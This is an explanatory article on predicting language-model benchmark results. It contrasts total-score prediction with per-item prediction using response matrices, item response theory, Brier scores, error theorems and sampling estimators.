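# Predicting a model's benchmark score versus predicting its result on each item

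## What is predicted when a benchmark result is predicted?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to an AI model to measure what it can do. Each question or task is an item (papers also say sample, instance or example), and a grader, usually a program, marks the model's answer right or wrong. The number on leaderboards and in product announcements is the total score, usually the share of items the model got right. Researchers try to predict results they have not measured because running a benchmark takes time and money, and sometimes the model does not exist yet or the question has only just come in from a user. They can predict the total score or the result on each item, and predicting one well does not guarantee predicting the other well.

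*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) breaks an evaluation into three steps: selecting the items, scoring each answer, and aggregating the scores into one number. Ordinary accuracy is the special case that uses every item, scores each answer 0 or 1, and takes the mean. Predicting a model's benchmark score differs from predicting its result on each item because of the aggregation step.

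### The response matrix

Before they are averaged, the scores form a response matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per item. In the made-up example below, 1 means a right answer and 0 means a wrong one.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4/6 |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4/6 |
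| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/6 |

A model's total is the mean of its row. Models A and B have the same total, but on four of the six items one is right and the other is wrong. A score of 4 out of 6 is not enough to work out a model's row, because 15 different rows have that mean. On a benchmark of 100 items, about 10^29 different rows give a score of 50%.

Real matrices also contain models with nearly equal scores but different strengths. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a matrix of 1,348 language models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two of the models, OpenBuddy Llama-3-70B and Smaug Llama-3-70B, score 64.97% and 64.85%, a gap of seven answers, but OpenBuddy is better at ordering adjectives correctly and Smaug is better at logical deduction about three objects.

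Reporting a separate score for each task helps, but a task score is still an average over items. Luo and colleagues also compare two variants of Mistral 7B whose totals differ by only four correct answers on a 250-item task about humorous misspellings of names. One variant leads by about 30 percentage points on items whose correct option is A, and the other by about 35 points on items whose correct option is C.

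### Four prediction problems

Predicting a benchmark result can mean filling in quite different parts of the matrix.

| Problem | What the predictor has seen | Total-level prediction | Item-level prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model tested on a few items | Full rows for older models; the new model's results on a few items | Its score on the whole benchmark | Its result on each item it has not tried |
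| A known model on new items | The model's results on other items; the new items | Its score on the new set | Its result on each new item |
| A new model on new items | Older models' rows; the new model's results on a few old items; the new items | Its score on the new set | Its result on each new item |
| A model not yet built | Older models' results; facts such as planned size and computing power for training | Its score on release | The items it will solve |

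Suppose model D joins the matrix above and an evaluator runs it on items 1, 2 and 5 only. A total-level prediction for D is one number, such as 3 out of 6. An item-level prediction gives a separate result for each of items 3, 4 and 6. Prabhu, Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Lifelong Model Evaluation in an Era of Rapid Progress*, work on this problem for image classifiers, with test sets of up to 1.98 million images. They keep the matrix of past results and reuse it for each new model. When a new image is added, they run a few of the known models on it and predict the results of the others.

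That shortcut needs a correct answer for the new item, and in everyday use there is none. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, therefore predict from the text of the question. They use an assessor, a separate predictor that estimates whether a model will succeed before the model answers. For a known model, they can train an assessor on that model's past results. For a new model, they first run the model on a small reference set. They then give its successes and failures, along with the text of the new question, to an assessor trained on the results of many older models.

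A model that has not been built yet has no answers to learn from. Pacchiardi and colleagues point to two earlier studies that instead tried to predict total scores on BIG-Bench tasks from a model's parameter count and training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits one statistical model across many benchmarks, uses average scores partly because many benchmarks have no item results available. As a result, splitting a benchmark arbitrarily in two makes it count double, even though the answers are the same.

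### Why an item has a pass probability

A prediction about an item can be a yes or no, or a probability that the model answers correctly, such as 70%. The probability carries more information. Rounding it at 50% gives a yes or no, and averaging the probabilities over all items gives a predicted benchmark score.

Probabilities also suit the way language models produce answers. A model writes its answer one token at a time, normally picking each token at random from weighted candidates, so two runs on the same question can give different answers. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calls this variation prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which arises because the evaluator happened to pick these questions rather than other, equally good ones.

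Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the draw, to zero makes the model always take the top candidate. This reduces the variation but does not eliminate it. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on which other requests they are processing, so the sums differ in their last digits. When two candidates are nearly tied, this difference can change which one ranks first. Some models do not accept a temperature setting, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the three OpenAI models that Xu and Wu (2026) tested in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*.

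A model's pass probability on an item is the chance that it answers correctly. Each 1 or 0 in the matrix is one random draw with that probability. Evaluators estimate the probability by asking the same question repeatedly. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) uses five answers per question, so the only possible estimates are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Xu and Wu use 50. If the true probability is one half, the standard error is about 22 percentage points with five answers and about 7 with 50.

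Two models with the same average score can differ in how predictable their item results are. If model X has a 0.5 probability of passing each of two items, while model Y always solves one and never solves the other, both average 50%. In Wang's terms, all of X's variance is prediction noise and all of Y's is data noise. Yes-or-no predictions of each item's result can be perfect for Y but no better than a coin flip for X.

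The target also depends on how many tries the model gets. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) treats the expected success rate and whether the answer is right under a fixed answering rule as separate targets. If a model has a 0.3 probability of answering an item correctly, a single answer is usually wrong, but at least one of five independent answers is right 83% of the time.

### How to mark a prediction

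In a two-item example, a predictor gave a model a 0.9 chance of solving item 1 and a 0.4 chance of solving item 2. The model solved item 1 and missed item 2, so its item scores are 1 and 0 and its benchmark score, their average, is 0.5.

Total error is the absolute difference between the predicted and the true total. The predicted total is (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65, so the total error is 0.15.

Item error is the mean absolute difference between predicted and true item scores, here (0.1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.25. For yes-or-no predictions, it is the share of items the predictor got wrong. Someone who predicted "no" for item 1 and "yes" for item 2 would have an item error of 1 but a total error of 0. Prabhu and colleagues prove that this mismatch is possible on benchmarks of any size.

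Calibration compares predicted chances with outcomes across groups of items. Of the items given a 70% chance, the model should solve about 70%. The model solves one of our two items, so a predictor that gives both 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on them. If it gives both 0.9, the solved share is 0.4 below the forecast. Two items are far too few to judge calibration, so this only illustrates the calculation. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that states only 90% or 70% confidence and is right exactly that often.

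*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) points out that a predictor can be perfectly calibrated just by giving the overall success rate for every item, which doesn't help tell one item from another.

The Brier score does reflect the difference. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted chances and the 0-or-1 outcomes, so lower is better. If the model solves the first item and fails the second, the chances 0.9 and 0.4 score (0.01 + 0.16)/2 = 0.085, while 0.5 for both items scores 0.25. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for assessors, gives a baseline for comparison. If a model solves a share q of the items, always predicting q scores q(1 − q). This baseline is 0.09 for a model that solves 90% of a benchmark, so a Brier score is hard to interpret without the model's success rate.

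The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs. He summed the squared differences between forecast and outcome for both "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his scores are twice those given by today's usual version. His ten sample forecasts scored 0.19, compared with 0.42 for forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time.

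Brier wanted a score that rewards forecasters for stating the probabilities they believe, and item error does not do this. Suppose the pass probability is 0.7 and a predictor knows it. Measured against a single answer, the expected item error is 0.42 for stating 0.7 and 0.30 for stating 1, so a predictor trying to minimise item error does better to state 1. The expected Brier score is 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.30 for stating 1. If the evaluator instead asks the question many times and uses the measured pass probability as the item's score, item error no longer favours rounding.

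### The simplest formula for a chance

Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, offers a way to get such chances out of a response matrix. The simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, assigns each AI model one number for ability and each item one number for difficulty. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, start from this form:

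chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of ability minus difficulty. With ability 2 and difficulty 1, the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. When ability equals difficulty, it is 0.5. Fitting the formula means finding the abilities and difficulties that make the observed 1s and 0s most probable, often with a penalty on extreme values.

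For a new model tested on a few items, an evaluator can hold the item difficulties fixed, estimate a single ability from the model's answers, and calculate its chance of answering every other item correctly. Hofmann and colleagues estimate ability this way, using a slightly richer formula fitted to 102 older models. An item that no model has answered has no estimated difficulty, so predicting results on new items requires another source of information.

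It also leaves out differences in which items each model is good at. A model with more ability gets a higher chance of success on every item, and two models with equal ability get the same chance as each other on every item. In the Rasch model, equal totals on the same items mean equal estimated abilities, so models A and B from the made-up matrix would get the same chance on item 5, which B solved and A missed. Among several richer versions, one by Luo and colleagues adds a term for how well a given model suits a given item.

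### What hangs on the distinction

A tie in total scores can mislead someone choosing a model for one kind of work, as with OpenBuddy and Smaug. The choice also depends on whether a task needs one success or success every time. Model X from the two-item example has a 97% chance of solving each item at least once in five tries, but only a 3% chance of solving it all five times, while model Y always solves one item and never solves the other. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) examined 118 pairs of models whose average success across different formulations of the questions was within two points. In 53% of the pairs, a measure of occasional success and a measure of reliable success ranked the two models in opposite orders.

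Routing means sending each question to the model most likely to answer it well. A router given only total scores has no reason to split the questions between A and B. One that could predict the result on each item would send items 2 and 4 to A and items 5 and 6 to B, and would get all six right, while each model alone gets four. The predictions also have to be specific. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* defines pass probability separately for each language, because translating a maths problem can make it easier or harder for the same model.

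Companies that build on a commercial model often have to replace it because, as Xu and Wu note, vendors retire old versions on a published schedule. A higher total score does not show that the replacement is safe. *AI is ready, but are the students. From answer-making to sense-making* (2026) compared GPT-4 with GPT-5 on a 26-item physics test about reading graphs. The average share of correct attempts rose from 43% to 84%, but on one item it fell from 81.6% to 40%, apparently because GPT-5 misread the graphs offered as answers. Smaller changes can also matter. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), a coding model solved 52 of 150 software tasks both before and after its developers added instructions without retraining it, but only 37 of the solved tasks were the same. Some of that difference may be prediction noise, which a single run in each condition cannot separate from the effect of the instructions.

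Item-level predictions also help a reviewer decide which of a model's answers to check. A predicted total of 90% implies about ten mistakes in a hundred answers but doesn't show which ten, so the reviewer has to read all hundred or sample at random. With a predicted chance of success for each item, the reviewer can start with the answers least likely to be correct. Cong and colleagues suggest this for schools that use language models to grade short written answers. Among the 17 models they tested, even those with similar overall scores differed in how steeply their accuracy fell as the student answers became harder to grade. On the hardest fifth of one dataset, Gemma-3-12B graded 16.6% of answers correctly and Llama-3.1-8B only 2.1%, so a teacher using either would want to read those answers personally.

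## Can a predicted total be exact while the items behind it are wrong?

Yes, as a six-item example from Prabhu and colleagues shows. A model fails the first three items and solves the last three, so its row in the response matrix is 000111. The predicted row is 111000. The predicted total of 3 out of 6 matches the true total, so the total error is 0. All six item predictions are wrong, so the item error is 1.

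Researchers who develop efficient ways of estimating a benchmark score usually test them by comparing the predicted total with the true one. Prabhu and colleagues call this measure "highly unreliable" because a method can pass the test by predicting the right number of 1s, even if it assigns them to the wrong items. Whether this criticism is fair depends on what the prediction is for. An error of 0 shows that the predictor got the total right, but Prabhu and colleagues want to predict the whole row, and 111000 gets every item wrong.

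### How the mistakes cancel

A yes-or-no prediction can go wrong in two directions. Call it a false pass when the predictor expects success and the model fails, and a false fail when the predictor expects failure and the model succeeds. Each false pass raises the predicted total by one item and each false fail lowers it by one, so:

item error = share of false passes + share of false fails

total error = the difference between the two shares, ignoring the sign

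Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 items, and a predictor wrongly marks 12 items as passes and 10 as fails. The predicted total is 70 + 12 − 10 = 72, which is off by only 2 points even though 22 of the 100 item predictions are wrong.

Comparing two accuracies involves the same subtraction. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) compares AI judges, which try to identify the source of a failure, with a simple predictor. The gap in accuracy equals the share of records that only the judge gets right minus the share that only the predictor gets right. The gap can be small even when both shares are large, so the paper reports both shares. Anyone testing item predictions could likewise report both false passes and false fails, since their difference gives the error in the predicted total and their sum gives the number of items predicted wrongly.

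### How wrong the items can be

Theorem 2.1 in the paper by Prabhu and colleagues turns the six-item example into a general rule. Let a be the true total, written as a share between 0 and 1. For any row of true results, there is a prediction with a total error of 0 and an item error of

2 · min(a, 1 − a),

where min means the smaller of the two numbers.

The proof builds such a prediction from the model's true results. For a model that solves 70 of 100 items, it first changes all 30 failures to predicted successes, which raises the predicted total to 100. It then changes 30 of the real successes to predicted failures, which is possible because there are 70 of them. The predicted total is 70 again, but 60 of the 100 predictions are wrong, an error rate of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. For a model that solves fewer than half the items, the construction starts by changing the successes instead. For a model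 that solves exactly half, it reverses every result, as in the six-item example.

The published proof shows only that an item error this large can occur. One more step proves that it can't be larger. When the total is exact, there are as many false passes as false fails. There can't be more false passes than items the model failed (a share of 1 − a), or more false fails than items it solved (a share of a). Since the two kinds of mistake are equal in number, each is at most the smaller of those shares, and the total item error is at most twice the smaller share.

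The worst case is unlikely to arise by chance, because it requires the predicted failures to fall on items the model solves. A more natural comparison is a predictor that has the correct total but no information about the items, and so places the right number of successes at random. The model solves a share a of the items, and each of these gets a predicted failure with probability 1 − a. The model fails the remaining share, 1 − a, and each of these gets a predicted success with probability a. The expected item error is therefore a(1 − a) + (1 − a)a, or 2a(1 − a).

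| True total | Item error with random placement, 2a(1 − a) | Largest item error with an exact total, 2 · min(a, 1 − a) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The errors in both columns shrink as the model gets better, because there are fewer failures to misplace. At a true total of 0.98, even the worst prediction with an exact total has an item error of only 0.04. Random placement also gets closer to the worst case, producing half as many mistakes at 0.5 and nine tenths as many at 0.9. When a model gets nearly every item right, a small item error may therefore reflect no knowledge of which items it fails.

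### What good item predictions guarantee about the total

The error in the total can never exceed the item error. The total error is the difference between the share of items wrongly predicted as correct and the share wrongly predicted as incorrect, while the item error is the sum of those shares. The rule also holds when the predictions are probabilities, because overestimates and underestimates can offset each other when the signed differences are averaged, but not when their sizes are.

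A predictor that is right about every item is therefore right about the total. But an item error of 0.15 guarantees only that the predicted total is within 15 percentage points of the true one. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 items and the predictor makes 15 mistakes. The predicted total is 75 if all 15 are false passes and 45 if all are false fails. With 8 false passes and 7 false fails, it is 61, which is as close as it can get because an odd number of mistakes can't cancel completely.

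The error in a predicted total depends more on how the mistakes split between false passes and false fails than on how many there are. A predictor with 20 false passes and 20 false fails gets the total exactly right, while one with 5 mistakes in the same direction is 5 points off. A predictor trained only on results from older, weaker models might predict that a much stronger new model will fail items that the new model solves, and most of the predictor's mistakes would then be false fails. Testing the predictor on more items would not make these mistakes cancel.

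### When the two errors disagree about which predictor is better

Since the total error depends on the direction of the mistakes and the item error does not, the two can rank the same predictors in opposite orders. Take a model that solves 90 of 100 items, and three predictors:

| Predictor | False passes | False fails | Item error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts success on every item | 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
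| Places 90 successes at random (expected values) | 9 | 9 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Names 10 items as failures and is right about 4 | 6 | 6 | 0.12 | 0 |

Predicting success on every item gives a lower item error than placing successes at random, but a higher total error. Neither method uses information that distinguishes one item from another. Without such information, predicting success on every item gives the lowest possible item error for any model that solves more than half of them.

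The third predictor marks 10 items as failures and finds 4 of the 10 real ones, where random choice would find one on average. Its item error is still higher than that of the predictor that marks every item a success. To beat that predictor while keeping the total exact, it would have to find more than half of the real failures. So item error, like total error, is a flawed measure of knowledge about items, because it can rank a predictor with some information about which items fail below one with none.

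An earlier version of the same work dealt with this problem by correcting for chance. Prabhu, Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *Lifelong Benchmarks*, reported total error and item error alongside Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond what chance would produce. For these predictions it comes to

kappa = 1 − (item error / item error expected by chance),

where the chance value is what the predictor would get on average if someone shuffled its predictions among the items. Shuffling makes no difference to a predictor that says "success" everywhere, so its kappa is 0. Random placement also has an expected kappa of about 0. The third predictor gets 1 − 0.12/0.18, or about 0.33, so kappa puts the one with some knowledge of the items first.

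*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020), which compared the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people, explains the reason for the correction. Two observers who are both usually right will agree on many images even if their mistakes are unrelated, so raw agreement means little without subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is negative when agreement is worse than chance, although *Lifelong Benchmarks* gives its range as 0 to 1. For example, the prediction 111000 for the row 000111 has a kappa of −1.

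*Lifelong Benchmarks* also reported correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 between predicted and true totals across models on its two benchmarks. A high correlation does not require small errors in the totals, since a method that put every model's total exactly 10 points too high would still have a correlation of 1. The version that Prabhu and colleagues presented later that year at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS uses item error for its main results.

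### The test on constructed predictions

Prabhu and colleagues note that a theorem about the worst case does not show that anything like it happens in practice, so they ran a test on their two image benchmarks. For each model, they took the true number of correct answers, k, and predicted k ones followed by zeros for the remaining images. The total error was 0 because they supplied the total, but the item error was 0.4 to 0.5. Their own method, Sort & Search, had an item error of 0.15 to 0.17. It ranks images by difficulty, and in this test it was given the new model's results on only 100 of them.

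No published method produced the predictions with the high item error. Prabhu and colleagues cite several methods that predict only totals, including LOVM and Flash-HELM. Those methods don't predict results on single items, so they have no item error. Calculating one requires assigning the predicted successes to particular items, and in this test they were assigned to the first images in the list.

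If the order of the list is unrelated to difficulty, this is the same as random placement, and the results fit that reading well. The formula 2a(1 − a), which never exceeds 0.5, is at least 0.4 for true totals from about 28% to 72%. Prabhu and colleagues report accuracies from about 10% to 70% for the 167 models they ran on the larger benchmark, so random placement would give item errors of 0.4 or more over much of that range. The weakest models can't have item errors that high, because the theorem caps the error at 0.20 for a model that is right 10% of the time when the total is exact. The reported item errors are presumably averages over models.

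Sort & Search also predicts a run of ones followed by a run of zeros, but it first sorts the images from easy to hard, so the gap between 0.4–0.5 and 0.15–0.17 mostly reflects how useful the sorting is. The gap is weak evidence against judging methods by their predicted totals, because the comparison included none of the methods that people judge that way.

A fairer test would take methods that predict each item, choose among them by total error, and then check their item errors. The paper contains one relevant comparison, between Sort & Search and a rival method that copies the results of the most similar older model. With 8,192 tested images, the rival's item error was nowhere near 0.4 and only about one percentage point higher than Sort & Search's. Real models share many of their successes and failures, so a predictor that uses their past results tends to get many items right and the total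 roughly right. The constructed predictions prove that a predictor can get the total exactly right without any information about the items, but they don't show how often this happens with real predictors.

### Predicting chances instead of yes or no

Some of the conflict between the two errors arises because every prediction must be a yes or a no. If the true total is 0.9, a predictor with no information about the items must either predict success on all of them and overshoot the total, or predict failure on a random tenth of them and get more items wrong. If it can give probabilities, it can assign 0.9 to every item, which makes the predicted total exact and gives a Brier score of 0.09. For yes-or-no predictions, the Brier score equals the item error because every squared difference is 0 or 1, so predicting success on every item scores 0.10 and placing the failures at random scores 0.18.

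The predictor that named ten failures and was right about four can score better by giving probabilities. The model solves 6 of the 10 items the predictor named and 84 of the other 90. If the predictor gives each item in the first group a 0.6 chance of being solved and each item in the second a 0.933 chance, the predicted total is still 0.9 and the Brier score falls to 0.08, the lowest of all.

Larger differences between items make the advantage clearer. Suppose a model passes each item in the easier half of a benchmark with probability 0.9 and each item in the harder half with probability 0.3, so its expected total is 0.6. The next table compares the average scores of four sets of predictions over many repetitions, with a single answer per item in each repetition.

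| Prediction for the easier half / harder half | Predicted total | Expected item error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 / 0.3 (the true chances) | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 / 0.9 (the true chances swapped) | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| 1 / 0 (the true chances rounded) | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The first three rows all have the right expected total, although one gives every item the same probability, one gives the true probabilities and one swaps the probabilities of the two halves. Their Brier scores differ. Replacing the constant 0.6 with the true probabilities lowers the score by 0.09, which is the variance of the pass probabilities, since each is 0.3 away from the average and 0.3² is 0.09. If the model had the same pass probability on every item, the constant prediction would already be the best possible.

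The total will still vary from run to run. With 100 items and independent answers, it is typically about 0.04 above or below 0.6. Even a predictor given every item's pass probability can't remove this prediction noise.

The last row has the lowest item error in the table but gets the total wrong by 10 points. Rounding ignores the 10% failure rate on the easier half and the 30% success rate on the harder half, and these don't cancel out. Simple algebra shows why rounding still lowers item error, as it did for the single item with a pass probability of 0.7.

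### Why absolute error rewards rounding

Suppose an item has pass probability p and a predictor states the chance q. If the model succeeds, the absolute error is 1 − q. If it fails, the error is q. The expected absolute error is therefore

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p).

For p = 0.7, the expected error is 0.7 − 0.4q, so each increase of 0.1 in the stated chance q lowers it by 0.04. The predictor therefore does best by stating 1 rather than 0.7. When p is below 0.5, the expected error rises with q, and the best statement is 0. When p is exactly 0.5, the expected error is the same for every q.

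The Brier score squares the errors, and its expected value works out to

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first part is the randomness of the answer itself, which the predictor can't change. The second part is the penalty for stating a chance other than the true one, and it is zero only when q = p. Absolute error rewards predicting the median of the outcomes, which is 1 when success is more likely than failure, while squared error rewards predicting their mean, which is p.

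A predictor that assigns each item its true chance of being answered correctly gets the lowest possible expected Brier score, and the average of those chances is the expected overall score. Such a predictor therefore faces no trade-off between predicting the items and predicting the overall score.

Recent work still uses absolute error to judge predicted chances of a correct answer. In *Latency-Response Theory Model*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended item response theory to use the length of a model's written-out reasoning as well as whether its answers are right. They fitted the item properties on 100 language models, then predicted how the remaining 28 would do on held-out questions from a pool of 100 competition mathematics problems. The mean absolute difference between predicted chances and 0-or-1 results was 0.183 for their method and 0.269 for ordinary item response theory. Their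 method also had the lower error in each of the five held-out groups of questions.

That is a reduction of about a third. In the table above, rounding the true chances also cuts the item error by a third, from 0.30 to 0.20, but it adds no knowledge and makes both the Brier score and the total worse. The method may well predict better, since it uses reasoning length, which ordinary IRT does not. But the improvement could also come partly from predicting chances closer to 0 and 1. Brier scores for the same predictions could help separate these two explanations, which absolute error can't do.

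Real predictors estimate chances imperfectly, and one can still predict the total better while another predicts the items better. Suppose a predictor adds 0.05 to each of the true chances in the example, giving 0.95 and 0.35. Its predicted total is 5 points too high, while predicting 0.6 for every item still gives the exact total. Yet its expected Brier score is 0.1525, far better than the constant prediction's 0.24. Adding the same amount to every chance raises the expected Brier score only by the square of that amount, here 0.0025, so a predictor can score very well on the items and still miss the total by several points.

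## When is the total all that needs to be predicted?

The total is enough when the decision would be the same whichever items the model got right. Suppose a company expects 10,000 customer questions a month, much like those in a benchmark, and a person has to take over whenever the model fails. If the model scores 80%, the company needs staff for about 2,000 questions. A predictor that gets the total right is enough to plan the staffing, even if its item predictions are as bad as Theorem 2.1 allows.

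A predicted total is enough for developers who test a model at regular points during training, since they mainly want to know whether it is still improving. It is also enough for a buyer who will use one model for every question and for whom every mistake is about equally bad. Errors in predicting single items don't matter to these people if they cancel out in the total.

Some methods predict a model's total score without predicting its result on any item. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) divides the field into two problems. In the familiar one, a new model is tested on a few items. In the other, score completion, the evaluator fills in a model's missing score on a task from existing results. BenchPress, the predictor in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), uses a table of benchmark scores to predict scores on 133 benchmarks.

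### Counting without classifying well

Quantification means estimating how many cases are positive, but not which ones. In *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, Forman (2005) distinguished it from the usual goal of classifying each case correctly. He was concerned that the share of positives often differs between the training data and the data a classifier is later used on. On a benchmark, a positive is an item the model answers correctly, and the share of positives changes with every new model.

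The simplest method, classify-and-count, predicts whether the model will pass each item and counts the predicted passes. The count is wrong unless false passes and false fails are equal in number. Kloos, Meertens and colleagues warn that even an accurate classifier often produces a biased count.

Adjusted classify-and-count corrects for the classifier's known error rates. Suppose an assessor predicts success on 80% of the items a model solves and on 10% of the items it fails. If the model solves a share a of the benchmark, the assessor will predict success on a share

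0.8a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.7a.

If the assessor predicts success on 59% of the items, then a = (0.59 − 0.1)/0.7 = 0.7. This total is exact, even though the assessor is still wrong about 17% of the items and the correction doesn't show which ones.

*Semi-Automated Estimation of Weighted Rates* reports that others derived this correction before Forman, and that it works well under certain conditions. One is that the error rates stay the same in the new case. If the assessor in the example predicts success on 20% of the new model's failures instead of 10%, it will predict success on 62% of all items, and the corrected total will be 74% instead of 70%. The paper also credits Forman with extending quantification to total costs, which would suit a buyer for whom some mistakes are more expensive than others.

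Averaging calibrated chances gives an estimate of the total without a yes-or-no prediction for each item. Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *SignalCount*, use this method in a commercial tool that estimates how many records match a written description. In their illustration, a hospital wants to know how many of 50,000 patients stopped taking a drug because it didn't work. A fast classifier processes 1,000 of the records and gives 50 a 0.8 chance of matching and the rest a chance of zero. The average chance is 0.04, so the estimate for all 50,000 is 2,000 patients. If the chances are calibrated, the estimate is right on average, although nobody knows which of the 50 patients match.

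They compared this method with three others on 208 past counts whose true values they knew. The last three columns of the table show the sum of the estimates divided by the sum of the true counts, so 1 is ideal.

| Method | Median error | True share 1–5% | True share 5–20% | True share above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging calibrated chances | 29.6% | 1.58 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| Adjusted classify-and-count | 52.5% | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
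| Averaging with a similar correction | 83.8% | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Counting classifier scores of 0.35 or more | 21.6% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

Averaging had a lower median error than either corrected method, and a simple count with a well-chosen threshold had an even lower one. But with the threshold at 0.1, the simple count's error rose to 157.5%. This is a company's study of its own product, and most of the true shares were below 5%, where the corrected methods do badly. Benchmark scores are usually much higher. At higher shares, the corrected methods came within 8% of the truth in aggregate, so the ranking by median error probably doesn't apply to benchmarks.

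Their calibration finding matters more for benchmarks. Over 1.66 million records, the probabilities from an early version of the tool added up to 1.01 times the number of actual matches, but only because errors cancelled across descriptions. The estimates came to 2.26 times the true number for descriptions that matched fewer than 1% of the records, and 0.90 times for descriptions that matched more than 20%. An assessor calibrated on the pooled results of many models could go wrong in the same way, with totals too high for weak models and too low for strong ones.

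### Why a total is easier to predict than an answer

Suppose an evaluator knows a model's exact pass probability p on every item of a 500-item benchmark. A single answer has variance p(1 − p). If the answers are independent, the variance of the total, expressed as the fraction of items correct, is the mean of p(1 − p) divided by the number of items. If that mean is 0.15, the variance is 0.15/500 = 0.0003 and the standard deviation is about 0.017, so the total typically varies by about 1.7 percentage points from run to run.

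Individual answers remain uncertain. An item with p(1 − p) = 0.15 has a pass probability of about 0.82 or 0.18, so even the best yes-or-no prediction is wrong 18% of the time. Two independent answers to an item differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so if the model took the benchmark twice, about 150 of the 500 answers would switch between right and wrong, though the two totals would typically differ by only about 12.

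A predictor's own mistakes can average out too. If its predicted probabilities are off by 0.2 on every item, in random directions, these errors typically shift the predicted score on a 500-item benchmark by 0.9 percentage points. Mistakes in the same direction don't average out, however many items the benchmark has.

### What a random sample achieves

An evaluator who wants only the total can run the model on a random sample of items and report the share it gets right. For a model with a true total of 70%, the standard error with 100 items is

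√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046,

or 4.6 points. About two samples in three will land within that distance of the true total. Halving the error takes 400 items. If the sample is a large part of the benchmark, the error is somewhat smaller: for 100 items out of 500 it is 4.1 points.

This method needs no older models or item predictions, and it works equally well for a model unlike any before it. A standard error of 4.6 points is small enough to tell a 50% model from an 80% one. But for two models near 70%, each tested on its own 100 items, the standard error of the difference is 6.5 points, so a two-point lead is very weak evidence that the leading model is better.

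Item predictions can make the sample more precise. The evaluator first predicts the model's result on every item in the benchmark, then checks the predictions on the tested items. A residual is the actual result minus the predicted one. The corrected estimate is

average prediction over all items + average residual on the tested items.

Suppose a model solves 73 of 100 tested items from a 1,000-item benchmark, and the predictions average 0.68 over those 100 items and 0.66 over the whole benchmark. The average residual is 0.73 − 0.68 = 0.05, so the estimate is 0.66 + 0.05 = 0.71. This is two points below the plain sample mean of 0.73 because, according to the predictions, the sample was slightly easier than the benchmark as a whole.

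If the predictor is too pessimistic by the same amount on every item, the residuals cancel the error completely. More generally, if the tested answers were not used to make the predictions, the estimate is right on average however bad the predictions are, although bad predictions make it noisier.

The standard error now depends on the variance of the residuals instead of the results. At 70% accuracy, the results have a variance of 0.21. If the predictions explain half of it, 0.105 remains, and with 100 tested items the standard error is √(0.105/100), or about 3.2 points. Without the predictions, the evaluator would have needed 200 items for the same precision. So item predictions can help even someone who cares only about the total.

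Randomness in the model's answers limits the gain, because the 0.21 is the sum of the mean p(1 − p) and the variance of the pass probabilities across items. If the mean p(1 − p) is 0.15, as in the 500-item example, a predictor can explain at most 0.06. Knowing every pass probability exactly would then lower the standard error from 4.6 points to 3.9. A predictor can explain half of the variance only if the model answers most items fairly consistently.

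### Eleven methods on similar and stronger models

Researchers have mostly tried to improve on the plain sample by choosing the items carefully. For Anchor Points, Vivek and colleagues grouped items that the same older models tended to get right, tested one item from each group, and weighted its result by the group's size. In tinyBenchmarks, Polo and colleagues fitted an item response model to older results and used it to predict the untested items. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) reports that tinyBenchmarks used the results of 319 models and estimated full scores to within about two points on average.

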